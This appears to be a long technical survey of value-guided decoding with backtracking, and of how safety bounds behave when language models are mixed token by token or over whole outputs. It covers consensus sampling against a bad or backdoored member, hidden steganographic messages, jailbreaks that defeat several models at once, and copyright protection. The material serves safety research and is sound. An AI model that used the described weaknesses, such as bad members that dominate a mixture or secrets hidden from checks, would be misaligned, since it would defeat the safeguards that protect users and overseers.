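Checking partial outputs can greatly reduce computation. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) take a base model that writes random bits and accept only the string of all zeros. For 20 bits, writing complete strings until one is right takes about 21 million model calls on average, while checking each bit as it appears takes 40. Their checker only shows whether an acceptable ending still exists, which is less information than a value function provides. Acceptable strings can therefore still appear in the wrong proportions, as in the earlier example with three-digit strings.

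### Two small errors and what they do

To estimate a value function, researchers usually let the base model finish many texts and train a network to predict the final scores. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the estimate $\hat V$ is always within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value, and gives two examples in which a sampler that only moves forward goes wrong.

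In the first, the base model picks a, b or c with equal probability at each of $n$ steps, and a text is acceptable if it contains no c. The target therefore picks a or b with equal probability at every step. The estimate is too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ whenever the latest token is a, and is otherwise exact. The sampler never writes c, but it picks a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$, which is 52.4% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

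This bias is the same at every step, but its effect on the distribution of whole texts grows. The expected number of a's rises in proportion to $n$, while the ordinary random variation in that number rises only with $\sqrt n$, so the bias becomes easier to detect as the text gets longer. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, is at least a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ until it levels off. Because the two distributions differ only in how often a appears, we can work out the distance directly from the binomial distribution:

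| Tokens | Share of a's | Distance from the target ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 52.4% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 52.4% | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 52.4% | 0.98 |

At 10,000 tokens the two distributions barely overlap, and at least half of the texts drawn from the target distribution are more than 80,000 times less likely under the sampler than under the target. Every text is still acceptable, so the error does not lower the sampler's task score, even though the sampler does not follow the target distribution. A large distance between distributions therefore need not mean worse answers.

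In the second example, the error does lower the reward. The base model writes random bits, the reward is the share of ones, and the target writes a one 73% of the time. The estimate is never off by more than a factor of two, but it lags one step behind the true value, so that $\hat V(sv) = V(s)$. The sampler therefore gets the same estimate for a zero as for a one, and this number cancels when it renormalises. The guidance has no effect, and the sampler writes ones 50% of the time, like the base model.

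A scorer that recognises a mistake only after the next line has this fault. Rohatgi and colleagues built a test in which networks develop the fault through training. Each segment of the text contains a choice, and the right one depends on whether a sum of earlier bits is odd or even, a pattern neural networks learn slowly. The next bit then reveals whether the choice was right. If the trained value function is accurate only at the revealing bits, a forward-only sampler guesses at each choice and completes ten segments without a mistake about once in a thousand attempts.

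For any estimate within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, the distance from the target after $n$ tokens is at most $n\sqrt{2\ln(1+\varepsilon)}$. This bound is weak, since for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, by the third token.

### Guidance that is exact for another target

Errors don't accumulate this way if the estimate is the exact value function of some other score. Rohatgi and colleagues call such an estimate consistent. The test is that the estimate at each prefix equals the average of the estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

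$$\hat V(s) = \sum_v p(v \mid s)\,\hat V(sv)$$

When this holds everywhere, the sampler produces exactly the distribution $p(y)\hat V(y)$, rescaled to sum to one. Its distance from the intended target is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1+\varepsilon)}$, with no factor of $n$. The a/b/c estimate does not meet this condition, because the weighted average of the estimates one token later is $1+\varepsilon/2$ times the true value of the prefix, but the estimate for the prefix itself is either 1 or $1+\varepsilon$ times that value.

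The condition on $\varepsilon$ is harder to meet than it looks because it covers complete texts as well as prefixes. If a consistent estimate drifts from the truth by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 2.7 after 1,000 tokens. The bound is already useless when the estimate is off by a factor of 1.65. Consistency prevents the sampler from adding errors, but it doesn't remove the errors in the learned target.

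Fine-tuning provides consistent guidance automatically. Let $p_T$ be a tuned version of the base model $p$, and let $R(s) = p_T(s)/p(s)$ be the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the whole prefix. Then

$$\sum_v p(v \mid s)\,R(sv) = R(s)\sum_v p_T(v \mid s) = R(s)$$

provided that the base model gives some probability to every token the tuned model might write. The ratio passes the test, and guiding the base model with it gives $p(v \mid s) \times p_T(v \mid s)/p(v \mid s)$, which is just the tuned model. This agrees with the paper's proposition on consistent guidance, which builds its "implicit" value function from the same ratio and concludes that the sampler reproduces the learned policy.

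Mixtures usually apply the ratio at some other strength $a$. The extension to this case is a derivation from the paper's definition, not one of its theorems. Replacing $R$ with $R^a$ gives

$$\sum_v p(v \mid s)\,R(sv)^a = R(s)^a\,Z_a(s), \qquad Z_a(s) = \sum_v p(v \mid s)^{1-a}\,p_T(v \mid s)^a$$

$Z_a(s)$ is the normaliser of the token-level mixture, which is a product when the strength $a$ is between 0 and 1 and a contrast when it is above 1. At any strength other than 0 or 1, $Z_a(s)$ equals 1 only where the two models give identical next-token probabilities. For example, if the base model gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and the tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then $Z_a$ is 0.89 at strength ½, exactly 1 at strength 1 and 1.64 at strength 2.

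This is harmless if $Z_a$ is the same for all prefixes of a given length, because we can rescale the estimates at each length without changing any token's probability. But real models disagree more after some prefixes than after others, so the proposition's condition fails and only the bound that grows with $n$ still applies. In that bound, the guidance error is the missing overlap factor.

Proxy tuning fails the test even at strength 1. It takes the ratio from a pair of small models but applies it to a large one, so the average in the test uses the large model's probabilities and need not equal $R(s)$. The combination is still a policy, so its own ratio to the large model is consistent. But this only makes it exact when the target is the combination itself, which is trivial in the same way that any mixture is optimal for some reward.

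Rohatgi and colleagues use their result to explain why, in earlier work, value functions obtained indirectly, through a tuned model, worked better for token-by-token guidance than networks trained to predict the score.

### Repairing errors by deleting tokens

When the guidance is inconsistent, a sampler can still recover if it is able to go back. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, or value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, which generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems. It works as follows:

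1. Start with the empty text.
2. At the current prefix $s$, give each possible next token $v$ the weight $p(v \mid s)\,\hat V(sv)$, as in forward-only guidance.
3. Give the deletion of the last token the weight $\hat V(s)$.
4. Choose among these options in proportion to their weights and carry out the choice. At full length, deletion is the only option.
5. After a fixed number of steps, return the text if it is complete, and otherwise run the walk again.

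(In the version for which they prove guarantees, the walk also stays where it is half the time.)

In the delayed example, the value of the latest bit arrives one step late, but the walk can still use it. In the middle of a text, the walk deletes a zero with probability 65% and a one with probability 41%, so ones survive more often. In the *a*/*b*/*c* example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the walk adds *a* too often, but it also deletes *a* with a higher probability than *b* (51.2% against 48.8%).

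These corrections cancel the errors exactly. If we weight each prefix by its probability under the base model, the flow of the walk from $s$ to $sv$ is $p(sv)\hat V(sv)$, and the flow back is the same. A complete text $y$ connects only to the prefix one token shorter, so in the long run the walk visits $y$ in proportion to $p(y)\hat V(y)$. If the sampler uses the true score for complete texts, this equals the target, $p(y)\tau(y)$. Errors at unfinished prefixes change how long the walk takes, but not the long-run proportions of complete texts.

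The walk is slow because it moves back and forth at random. With exact values, it is equally likely to add or delete a token, so it needs on the order of $n^2$ steps to cover a distance of $n$. The main theorem assumes that the true final score is available and that $\hat V$ is always within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. It guarantees any desired accuracy after a number of steps that grows as $n^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$, ignoring logarithms. The walk ends on a complete text with a probability of only about one in $n$, so the total grows as $n^3$, although a known modification reduces this to $n^2$, which is a million for 1,000 tokens.

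A second theorem requires estimates to be accurate only on average and doesn't require the true final score. It gives the weaker guarantee that, for most texts the target would write, the sampler's probability is too low by at most a factor proportional to $n$. Forward-only guidance can be off by a factor that grows exponentially.

The method could in principle turn a token-level product into a whole-output one, with one member as the base model and a power of the ratio between the members as the guidance. The ratio is exact for a complete text because nothing follows it, so the theorem's condition on final scores holds. The difficulty is with the other condition. In the earlier example, where two members disagree for ten tokens after x and agree after y, the overlap factor is 0.006 on one branch and 1 on the other. Even with the best rescaling, the estimates are wrong by a factor of about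 13, and the theorem's step count grows by the fourth power of that factor, or about 27,000 times. The theorem gives an upper limit, so the method may need fewer steps in practice, but the guaranteed number is practical only for members that agree closely.

Sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many texts in parallel, is an alternative to backtracking. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves strong guarantees for it under the same assumptions as VGB, with a parallel running time that grows as $n$ instead of $n^2$. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends backtracking to models that fill in tokens in any order, masking a token again instead of deleting it, and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends it to continuous outputs.

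### Brackets and test cases

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on two tasks from Botta and colleagues. The sampler in that earlier work deleted a fixed number of tokens whenever a trained checker rejected the text. VGB doesn't need this number to be set, because the estimated values determine how often it deletes.

The first task is to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order, known as a Dyck grammar. They trained a small language model on strings of 32 brackets, most of them square, then gave it a beginning made only of round brackets, which it had seldom seen. They trained a value function on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 completions with each sampler:

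| Sampler | Steps per text | Correct | Distinct correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Forward-only guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Allowing deletions raised accuracy from 58% to 93% with the same value function, but took 23 times as many steps. For someone who needs only one correct string, picking the highest-valued of eight candidates at each token takes less computation and is slightly more accurate, but it keeps producing the same few strings. The momentum variant tends to keep moving in one direction, so it wanders much less.

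The researchers tested this beginning and 11 other unusual ones, supplying the true score at the end and measuring how closely each sampler matched the correct distribution of opening brackets. VGB had a smaller error than forward-only guidance on all 12, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. The momentum variant did about as well as forward-only guidance. Rerunning the base model until it produces a correct string gives the exact distribution, and took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. VGB's advantage over retrying is therefore modest at this length, though the theory implies that the number of steps retrying needs grows exponentially with text length.

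In the second task, a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote a test case for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Each response had 32 tokens. Both samplers used the true score at the end, so all the test cases were valid and the comparison measured only their variety. VGB matched the correct distribution of list lengths better, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, a gap of about two standard errors. The samplers did not clearly differ in the types of object in the lists (0.017 against 0.014) or in the share of distinct test cases (37.4% against 37.0%). In a related test, the gain in accuracy disappeared when the value network received the model's internal state for only the latest token instead of an average over all the tokens so far.

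These experiments use texts of at most a few dozen tokens, and most save time by stopping the walk at the first complete text, a shortcut the theorems don't cover. They support the claim that backtracking repairs errors, but they don't test it at the lengths where forward-only guidance should do worst.

### What one token from another model costs

The results so far measure distance from a target distribution, but a user may care only about the final reward. The performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, shows how a change of policy affects that reward. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves it for tasks with discounted rewards. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, which fits text better.

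Let $V_\pi(s)$ now be the expected reward if policy $\pi$ continues from $s$. The advantage of a token is the change it makes to this expectation:

$$A_\pi(s,v) = V_\pi(sv) - V_\pi(s)$$

If a text receives its reward only at the end, then for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$V_{\pi'}(\text{start}) - V_{\pi}(\text{start}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[A_\pi(s_t, v_t)\big]$$

To prove the lemma, we sample a text from $\pi'$ and, after each token, record the expected reward if $\pi$ wrote the rest. The changes in this value add up to the final reward minus the expected reward before the first token. Averaging over texts from $\pi'$ gives the lemma.

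Losses therefore add up rather than multiply. If each token the new policy chooses lowers the reward expected from continuing with the old policy by at most 0.0001, then 1,000 tokens lower the expected final reward by at most 0.1. But the per-token limit must hold at prefixes that the new policy writes, which may be unlike any in the old policy's training data.

The lemma is especially simple when the mixture is an average, $\pi' = (1-\alpha)\,p_1 + \alpha\,p_2$. Member 1's tokens have an average advantage of zero under member 1, so only member 2's tokens contribute. The mixture beats member 1 exactly when member 2's tokens, at the prefixes the mixture writes, raise member 1's chance of finishing well on average. A token that would have suited member 2's continuation may still lower that chance. *FutureBridge* describes this problem for small models that receive tokens from large ones.

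Kakade and Langford studied this kind of mixture as a way to train policies. They keep an existing policy $\pi$ and, with a small probability $\alpha$ at each step, follow another policy $\pi'$ instead. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the average advantage of $\pi'$ over the states that $\pi$ visits, and let $M$ be the largest size of its average advantage in any single state. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor per step and $\eta$ the expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between zero and the maximum reward for one step, then

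$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

The first term is the gain we would expect if the new policy visited the same states as the old one. The second is a penalty for the chance that it doesn't. After $t$ steps, the probability that no action has come from $\pi'$ is $(1-\alpha)^t$, and in that case the states have the same distribution as under $\pi$ alone. For all other cases, the proof uses a worst-case bound.

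The training method, conservative policy iteration, repeatedly looks for a policy with a positive average advantage, mixes a small amount $\alpha$ of it into the current policy, and stops when it can't find one. Each round is guaranteed with high probability to improve the policy, because the method keeps $\alpha$ small enough for the first term to outweigh the penalty.

For a text of $n$ tokens with one reward at the end, the same proof shows that the gain is at least $\alpha n(\mathbb{A} - \alpha n M)$, where $\mathbb{A}$ is now the average advantage per token and $\alpha n$ is the expected number of tokens from the second policy. Since $\mathbb{A}$ can't exceed $M$, this bound can be positive only while $\alpha n$ is below 1. For a 1,000-token answer, $\alpha n$ is 10 if 1% of the tokens come from the second model, and 500 if the two models are averaged with equal weight.

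The bound allows for tasks in which one unfamiliar token makes everything after it as bad as possible. Kakade and Langford report that the bound is tight in a two-state example, so the worst case can happen. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models come close to this worst case.

### How often a wrong token matters

The best-known argument that they do starts from independent errors. If each token has a probability $e$ of being a fatal mistake, a text of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, this is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, who trace the argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, reject it for two reasons. Only some tokens can do serious damage, and a model often absorbs small slips, such as an odd synonym, without any effect on what follows. They replace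 the formula with

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of key tokens, the ones that can do serious damage. Each key token is wrong with probability $e_{\text{key}}$, and every other token with a far smaller probability, $e_{\text{non}}$. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others never fail, the text is correct 61% of the time.

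The evidence that key tokens are rare is reasonably good. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context, and adversarial tests in which changing 5% to 10% of well-chosen tokens reversed a model's decision. Neither result measures fatal errors directly. *R2R* comes closer. It compares a small and a large reasoning model and reports that about 5% of tokens changed the course of the reasoning.

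The paper's stronger claim is that $k$ grows more slowly than the text, so reliability falls gradually or levels off. The measured percentages don't support this hypothesis. If key tokens make up a steady 9% of the text, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, and reliability still decays exponentially, only more slowly. With a 1% error rate on key tokens, 40% of 1,000-token texts would be correct but only 0.01% of 10,000-token texts. The paper describes itself as "a synthesis, not a derivation" and notes that nobody has measured all the quantities in its formula on a single benchmark.

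Others argue that mistakes make further mistakes more likely. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) stresses that a model cannot take back a token it has written, so an early error stays in the text and may affect everything after it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) expresses this with a simple formula. The failure rate at step $t$ is $\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar q$ is the starting rate and $c$ measures the influence of earlier errors. If $\bar q$ is 0.1% and $c$ is 0.01, the failure rate reaches 14% by step 500. These values are only illustrative, and the paper presents the formula as qualitative and does not fit it to data.

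*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) offers a way to combine the two views. In its analysis, errors accumulate over a text, but earlier errors add to the total only once the model has committed to a meaning that rules out reaching the right answer. In terms of the performance difference lemma, an error the model can recover from has an advantage near zero, while an irreversible commitment has a large negative one. The total loss then depends on how many such commitments the text contains and how often the policy gets them wrong, and length affects the loss only through these commitments.

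How much an error matters also depends on the task. A model can write a correct proof after an awkward sentence, but one wrong bracket can make a Dyck string impossible to complete. In one of the bracket experiments, forward-only guidance most often made its first irreparable mistake at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 tokens, and the value estimates usually fell soon afterwards. A sampler that can delete tokens could have responded to that drop by going back, but a forward-only sampler had to finish a string that was already wrong.

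Most of the evidence for absorption comes from single models continuing their own text, and guidance adds a different kind of error. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish mistakes that vary between attempts, which a majority vote can remove, from systematic mistakes that recur in every attempt. A fixed guidance signal with a bias, like the one towards a in the first example, pushes every attempt in the same direction. If the bias affects only harmless tokens, the text can absorb it at any length, but if it affects the choice of method in a proof, the same wrong choice becomes more likely in every attempt and voting won't remove it.

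## Whether safety guarantees survive mixing: proofs and counterexamples

When a mixture averages its members' distributions over whole outputs, its risk (the probability of an unsafe output) is the weighted mean of its members' risks, so if every member's risk is low, the mixture's is too. Token-level mixtures and products lack this guarantee, and texts of two tokens are enough to show why.

### A counterexample with two tokens

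Suppose the only tokens are a and b, every text has two tokens, and only "ab" is unsafe. Member 1 writes a first with probability 0.9. After a, it writes a again with probability 0.9, and after b, it writes either token with equal probability. Member 2 writes b with probability 0.9 at each position, whatever came before. The mixtures below use equal weights.

| Output | Member 1 | Member 2 | Whole-output average | Whole-output product | Token-level average | Token-level product |
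|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 81% | 1% | 41% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| ab (unsafe) | 9% | 9% | 9% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| ba | 5% | 9% | 7% | 15% | 15% | 12.5% |
| bb | 5% | 81% | 43% | 45% | 35% | 37.5% |

Token-level mixing raises the risk from 9% to 25% because it relies on how the members behave after prefixes they rarely produce themselves. Member 2 nearly always follows a with b, but this does little harm when member 2 works alone, since only 10% of its texts begin with a. In the token-level mixtures, half of all texts begin with a. Suppose that a first token of a begins to answer a dangerous question, while b refuses. After a, a second a keeps the answer vague and b adds the dangerous details. Member 1 usually answers vaguely. Member 2 usually refuses but has no safeguard once an answer has begun, so in the mixture it can add the dangerous details to an answer that member 1 started.

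If we replace every 0.9 with 0.999 and every 0.1 with 0.001, each member writes "ab" only 0.1% of the time, but both token-level mixtures still write it 25% of the time. Limiting each member's risk therefore doesn't usefully limit the risk of a token-level mixture.

The whole-output product's problem instead comes from normalisation. Its raw score for "ab" is $\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.09} = 0.09$, no higher than either member's probability. But the members mostly write different things, so the raw scores of all four texts add up to only 0.448. Dividing by this total, the normaliser $Z$, raises 0.09 to 0.20. In general, Hölder's inequality limits the risk of a whole-output product to the weighted geometric mean of its members' risks divided by $Z$. With the 0.999 members, $Z$ is about 0.025 and the product writes "ab" 4% of the time, 40 times as often as either member.

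### What one bad member can do

In the counterexample, both members were fairly safe. If one of three members always writes unsafe text, an equal-weight average writes unsafe text at least a third of the time.

A product can do worse if the bad member puts all its probability on a single unsafe output. Every other output then has zero probability in the product, so after normalisation the product always generates the unsafe one, provided every other member gives it some probability. A normalised minimum fails in the same way. The softmax function gives every token a nonzero probability, so when models are mixed token by token, a bad member that is certain enough at each step can determine the whole text.

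Using the median limits this kind of control. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider a distribution that gives each output a probability proportional to the median of the members' probabilities. With two safe members and one bad one, the median can't exceed the higher of the two safe members' probabilities, however much probability the bad member gives the output. It also can't fall below the lower of the two, so the bad member can't block an output that both safe members give some probability.

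Normalising can still increase the risk. If a majority of members are safe, the risk of the median distribution is at most the sum of the safe members' risks divided by their overlap. Overlap here means the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe member assigns. (The overlap factor of a product uses a geometric mean instead.) For two safe members with a risk of 0.1% each and an overlap of 0.2, the bound is 1%. However, nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the median distribution, and calculating the bound requires knowing the safe members' overlap.

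### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues' practical method keeps the idea of agreement but adds the option of not answering. Suppose there are $k$ members, of which at least $s$ are safe, though we don't know which. Consensus sampling works as follows:

1. Pick a member at random and have it write a complete response.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ members gives to that response.
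3. Divide the mean of the $s$ lowest probabilities by the mean of all $k$, and accept the response with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. After a rejection, start again. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

A response that only one member was likely to write has a low ratio, so the algorithm usually rejects it. The algorithm needs no definition of "unsafe" and doesn't inspect the text. This matters for flaws that inspection can't find, such as a well-hidden vulnerability in code or a secret message encoded in ordinary-looking output (steganography).

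The main guarantee is that the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest members. The proof starts with a single round, where the chance of drawing a response $y$ is the mean of the $k$ members' probabilities for $y$. Multiplying by the acceptance ratio gives the mean of the $s$ lowest probabilities, so over $R$ rounds the chance of returning $y$ is at most $R$ times that mean. The $s$ lowest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities that the $s$ safest members assign to $y$. Summing over all unsafe responses gives the bound, which holds for any set of unsafe responses and any behavior of the other members.

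The chance of abstaining is $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ is now the sum, over all responses, of the mean of the $s$ lowest probabilities. In the two-token example, if we assume only that one of the two members is safe ($s=1$), $Z$ is 0.2:

| Rounds | Abstains | Returns "ab" | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% | 18% |
| 5 | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% | 90% |

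The guarantee counts abstaining as safe. When the algorithm does answer, it gives the unsafe answer "ab" 45% of the time, regardless of the number of rounds, although each of the two members writes "ab" only 9% of the time. A user who retries until the algorithm answers therefore has a 45% chance of getting an unsafe answer.

The chance of abstaining is bounded when a majority of the members are safe and their responses overlap. With three members, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. This limit falls below 10% after 22 rounds, but the risk may then be up to 22 times the safe members' average. If the safe members never write the same responses, an unsafe member can make the algorithm abstain every time.

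Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule does at least as well as their algorithm on both abstention and the worst-case risk factor. When the algorithm answers, it returns each response with probability proportional to the mean of the $s$ lowest probabilities that members assign to it. Any other rule that answers equally often must return some response more often than the algorithm does. If that response is the unsafe one and the $s$ members least likely to write it are the safe ones, the other rule has the higher risk factor. A rule with more information, such as a reliable test for unsafe text, could do better.

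The paper's first experiment used strings of 64 random bits. Two safe sources were nearly uniform, and a third hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in positions set by a key. Longer secrets appeared less often in the algorithm's output because the safe sources were less likely to produce them by chance. The algorithm abstained less often when it ran for more rounds.

The second experiment used 30 prompts and Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Two sources sampled from the model normally, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, although with so few prompts the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to 12%. The method abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four.

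This was an easy test because the two normal sources were the same model, which made their overlap 1, and the third source gave zero probability to every image except its own. Under these conditions the formula predicts abstention rates of 50% after one round and 6% after four, roughly matching the observed rates. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, and it doesn't show how independently trained models would perform.

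Independence also matters because the algorithm needs at least $s$ safe members. To defeat it with a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), an attacker must plant the same trigger in more than $k-s$ members. But some jailbreak prompts work on many models at once, and these may leave fewer than $s$ members safe.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the frequent abstentions and proposes a variant that always answers, returning one of the rejected drafts if every round fails. The variant's risk bound has an extra term, $(1-Z)^R$ times the risk of that draft. The paper treats this term as negligible for large $R$, but if $Z$ is one in a million, then after 1,000 rounds the term is still 99.9% of the draft's risk. Under Kalai and colleagues' theorem, no rule that always answers can guarantee a risk factor below $1/Z$.

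### What happens over many tokens

Consensus sampling judges complete responses, and applying the same rule to each token weakens the guarantee. Take $s=1$, and suppose a rule ensures that every token's probability is at most $R$ times its probability under each member $p_i$. Multiplying over a text of $T$ tokens gives

$$q(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} R\,p_i(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = R^T p_i(y)$$

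With a factor of only 1.01 per token, the limit after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000 times the member's risk.

In the worst case, a mixture always writes a text that each member alone would almost never write. Suppose that at every step member 1 writes u or v with equal probability, and member 2 writes u or w with equal probability. A normalised token-level minimum always writes u, doubling its probability at each step from 1/2 to 1. Each member alone would write 20 u's in a row about once in a million 20-token texts, but the mixture does so every time. A normalised whole-output minimum gives the same result, because the run of u's is the only text that both members can write. Consensus sampling with ten rounds returns that text about once in 100,000 attempts, and is safer here because it abstains the rest of the time.

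A per-token factor of exactly 1 doesn't grow with length, because $1^T = 1$. A token-level rule can achieve this by giving each token the minimum probability that any member assigns it, without renormalising, and abstaining with the leftover probability at each step. However, this rule rarely completes a long output. If the members' next-token overlap is 0.99 at every step, the chance of completing 1,000 tokens is about 0.004%.

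With $s$ of 2 or more, even a factor of 1 fails. If there are two members and both are assumed to be safe, the acceptance ratio is always 1, so consensus sampling is an equal-weight average. In the two-token example, it returns "ab" 9% of the time when applied to complete texts and 25% of the time when applied to each token, where it is the same as the token-level average. The bound at each step is relative to the average of the safe members at that step, and different members can supply different parts of an unsafe text.

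The same problem arises when a conversation or task takes several calls. Kalai and colleagues state that their bounds hold for one prompt at a time and that leaked information and risk can accumulate over repeated calls. For harms that fit in one response, the accumulation is mild because if each of $m$ calls has a risk of at most $R\varepsilon$, the chance that any response is unsafe is at most $mR\varepsilon$. For a harm assembled from several harmless-looking responses, the factors multiply. With $s=1$, the risk of the whole exchange is at most $R^m$ times the risk under the safe member, or about a million times for ten calls of four rounds each. With more than one safe member, one can begin a plan in one call that another continues badly in the next, as with the tokens in the two-token example. Kalai and colleagues also say that a set of unsafe outputs can't represent harms that arise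 over several interactions, and they leave the extension to agents for future work.

### Copyright and the overlap of real models

Consensus sampling grew out of a method for preventing models from reproducing copyrighted text. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model $p$ with a "safe" model $q_C$ that never saw the protected work $C$. In the stricter form of their definition, $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every protected work and every set of outputs $E$,

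$$p(E) \le 2^k\, q_C(E)$$

To build such a model, they divide the training data so that each work is in only one half, then train a model on each half. For any given work, one of the two models was trained without it. Combining the models with a normalised whole-output minimum gives a factor of $1/Z$, where $Z$ is their overlap. If each model outputs a different memorised work half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution that both share, the minimum and the whole-output product both remove the two works and keep the shared part.

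Vyas and colleagues measured how much such models differ, using pairs trained on separate halves of a web-text dataset. When they applied the minimum one token at a time, the average bound on $k$ was 0.508 bits per token for 125-million-parameter models and 0.228 bits for 350-million-parameter models. The mixtures predicted text slightly better than their member models.

A loss of 0.228 bits per token is small for one token, but over 100 tokens it would add up to 22.8 bits, a factor of about 7 million. Vyas and colleagues point out that copyright protection can tolerate this loss because the probability that a safe model writes a particular passage by accident falls faster, by about 3.2 bits per token. The probability of most safety failures doesn't fall this way as the text gets longer. If a model writes insecure code once in a million responses, that corresponds to only 20 bits, and the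 loss from mixing would reach that after about 87 tokens.

If overlap fell at this rate, two models writing 100 tokens would have an overlap of about one in 7 million, and whole-output consensus sampling with $s=1$ would need millions of rounds to produce an answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that independently trained models may overlap very little on long texts, but add that overlap may decline more slowly than this calculation suggests, because a good model tends to continue the conventions already used in the text. They expect more overlap on short, constrained answers such as yes-or-no decisions, and suggest steering large models towards the output of a small trusted one.

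Later copyright methods work one token at a time. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) found that a token-level product with fixed equal weights drifted towards one model, so its method gives less weight to whichever model has dominated the text so far. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a safe model with a more capable, risky one. At each token, it uses the weighted product that is closest to the risky model while staying within a set KL divergence of the safe one. Because these divergences add up over the text, the limits at each token also limit the divergence of the whole output.

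That limit grows with length, and *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) shows that it soon becomes useless. A KL limit of $K$ nats gives no protection against an event whose probability under the safe model is $e^{-K}$ or higher. He and colleagues used a setting of 3 nats per token, which gives a 200-token response a limit of 600 nats. A typical protected passage of 50 tokens has a probability of about $e^{-160}$ under the safe model, so the limit allows the mixture to reproduce it every time. In the experiments, copying occurred only at settings where the guarantee no longer excluded anything.

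Vijayavallabh instead proposes drawing $n$ complete drafts from the safe model and choosing one by any rule. No text can then be more than $n$ times as likely as under the safe model, whatever its length, because the chosen text must be one of the $n$ drafts. With 64 drafts, the probability of the same passage is at most about $10^{-68}$. The method can't do anything that the safe model never does, and it performed worse than anchored decoding with the same amount of computation.

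A bound on the probability of a complete text, even one that doesn't grow with length, may not limit what follows an unlikely beginning. In one of Vijayavallabh's examples, the safe model starts only one text in a million with 1, and writes a second 1 in one in a thousand of those. A rule chooses between two drafts from this model, preferring 11 to 00 and 00 to 10. No complete text becomes more than twice as likely, but after a first 1, the probability of a second rises from 0.1% to 99.95%.

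The same difficulty arises across separate prompts. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the definition of near access-freeness gives no guarantee over many prompts.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers use a similar bound in reinforcement learning, penalising a model for its KL divergence from a reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this penalty may not keep behaviour safe if the reference only imitates a policy we trust. Suppose the trusted policy never takes some action and the imitator gives that action a probability of 1%. A new policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the trusted policy.

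Their main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which is a whole-output average over every hypothesis about how the trusted policy behaves, with weights that change as evidence arrives. If a hypothesis has weight $w$, the average assigns every text at least $w$ times the probability that the hypothesis assigns it. A policy that behaves exactly as the hypothesis describes therefore has a total divergence of at most $\ln(1/w)$ from the average, however long it acts. The same bound applies to an average of language models, so a policy identical to a bad member with a weight of 1% is at most 4.6 nats from the average over a text of any length.

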